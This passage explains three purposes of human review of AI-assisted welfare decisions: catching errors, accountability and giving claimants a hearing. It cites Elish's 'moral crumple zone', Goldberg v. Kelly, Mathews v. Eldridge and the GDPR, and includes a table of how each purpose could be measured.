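A review that catches few errors may still provide accountability, meaning that a particular person or organization has to answer for a decision. Signing a refusal can help, but only if the signer had the power to decide otherwise. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Gaube and colleagues warn of a similar arrangement in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A caseworker with 90 seconds per claim is in that position, and a manager who set the workload should share the responsibility.

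Another purpose is to give people a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. Recipients must be able to present their case in person, challenge the evidence against them, and get a reasoned decision from someone impartial. The EU's GDPR has a related protection. When it allows a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can still ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

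People may value a hearing even when it doesn't change the result, because someone has listened to them and answered them. But hearings also help prevent mistakes. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could stop disability benefits without a hearing first. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

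Each purpose requires different steps, and so a different test of fidelity:

| Purpose | What the procedure needs | What an evaluator could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | A reviewer who can recognize and stop a wrong output | Catch rate and false-alarm rate |
| Accountability | A named decision maker with real authority and enough time, and a record of who set the conditions | Share of wrong decisions that the agency can trace to a cause and someone able to correct it |
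| A hearing | Notice, a chance to respond, and a decision maker who considers the response | Share of people who receive notice in time, and share of decisions that address what they said |

The benefits agency's five-step procedure does not give claimants a hearing. Caseworkers could follow it perfectly without any claimant learning that the AI system had recommended a refusal or getting a chance to explain a misleading payslip. Adding that chance would probably catch some errors that caseworkers could not find by reading the file more carefully, because the claimant may have a document that the file lacks.
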